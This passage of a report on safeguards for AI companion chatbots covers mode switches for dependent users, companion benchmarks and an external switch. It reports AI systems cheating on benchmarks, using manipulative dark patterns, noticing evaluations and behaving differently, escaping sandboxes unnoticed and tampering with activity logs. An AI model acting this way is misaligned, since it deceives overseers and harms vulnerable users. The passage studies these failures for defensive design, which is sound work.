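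Human-contact mode should never run silently, because the software would log a suicidal message and do nothing. Silent running also cannot show how people react to a mode change, because they never experience it. To learn that, the provider has to introduce reduced mode to a small group first and track how they respond.

ISO/IEC calls a review after launch "retrospective validation". The provider needs a record of each mode change, with the score, the threshold and any override. Staff should also check a random sample of users who never triggered a change, because complaints will come mainly from people who resent a restriction, and a user whose dependence went unnoticed has no reason to complain.

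Reviews need fixed dates because safeguards tend to weaken gradually. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen through reasonable decisions, such as granting exceptions and removing alert rules that have never caught anything. An upgrade can cause the same problem immediately if the detector's thresholds suit the old companion model's replies and the new model's replies are different. A provider should repeat its tests whenever it replaces the detector or the companion model.

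### Benchmarks for companion behaviour

Public benchmarks of how models talk to people can help a provider check whether reduced mode is less likely to encourage attachment. INTIMA, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) of the AI company Hugging Face, is the closest fit. It has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that people show towards companions, and it rates whether a reply reinforces the companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. All four models tested, from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

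DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues (2025), uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative design, including attempts to keep users by posing as a friend. Across 14 models, it found some form of manipulation in 48% of conversations on average. Companies have since replaced those models, so a provider would have to run the prompts again on its own model.

Newer tests cover related behaviour. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, introduced RealityTest, which checks in five languages, in text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. In December the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker of 17 benchmarks, including one on manipulative "dark patterns", as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. Another of its benchmarks measures how often models cheat to get a good score, and the rates ranged from 0.8% for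 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If companion behaviour varies nearly as much, a provider that switches to a cheaper model could undo its safeguards without changing any threshold.

INTIMA and DarkBench score replies to separate prompts, so they can't show whether a mode change comes at the right time. They are best for comparing modes. If reduced mode reinforces companionship as often as normal mode does, it has made the style plainer without reducing that behavior.

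### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that software behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is a safe assumption for a timer, but less safe for a language model that determines when the mode changes, such as a companion that decides when its user has become too dependent.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one pre-launch test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

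Model outputs express suspicion of a test less often in real use than during testing. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models, whose outputs expressed this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. In real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%.

A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a companion triggers reduced mode for 95% of dependent users when it suspects a test and 70% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, the testers will measure

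0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

If the system suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, its true rate is 72.5%, so it would miss more than one in four dependent users rather than the one in ten the testers would expect.

It is less clear whether real models behave like this. Noticing a test need not change what a model does. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed. The effect may even be the reverse. OpenAI found that the models most given to reasoning about how they would be graded followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). Much of this evidence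 comes from agents doing technical work, and companions may behave differently. A provider still can't correct its test results without knowing the size and direction of the error.

OpenAI's answer is to make tests more realistic and combine them with monitoring during use and AI agents that search for failures. Silent running also makes testing more realistic because it uses real conversations.

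### A switch outside the model

A provider can avoid part of the problem by having a small separate program, rather than the companion, control mode changes. The program counts the hours, receives the dependence score, applies the thresholds and changes the mode. It controls which model replies, what instructions that model gets and whether unprompted messages go out. Like the verified controller in Sha's design, it is simple enough for engineers to check completely, and it behaves the same way in a test as in use.

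The reminder can work entirely this way, since counting hours needs no language model, but reduced mode still needs a model to read the conversations and score them. That model should at least be separate from the companion, so a user can't plead with it directly, though they could still write messages meant to mislead it.

The detector should probably also come from a different model family than the companion, because AISI warns that related models may share blind spots. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which the related GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. When it was also given GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI did not explain why detection got worse, and in other research, access to a model's reasoning has helped monitors. But the result is a reason to test a detector with and without the companion's own account of the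 conversation.

The companion must not be able to alter the switch. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own activity logs. A companion chatbot has far fewer tools than these agents, but the provider should still store the switch and its records where the companion can't write to them.

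AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide. A detector can identify a user's growing dependence from what they write and how often they visit, without access to the companion's reasoning. A companion that subtly encourages the dependence is harder to catch.

A switch outside the model is also harder for the user to override. A user whose companion is in reduced mode will probably ask it to go back to how it was. If the mode is only an instruction to the model, a few persuasive messages may be enough to undo it. With an external switch, even if the companion agrees to the request, it can't send unprompted messages until seven days have passed and the score has fallen below 0.5.
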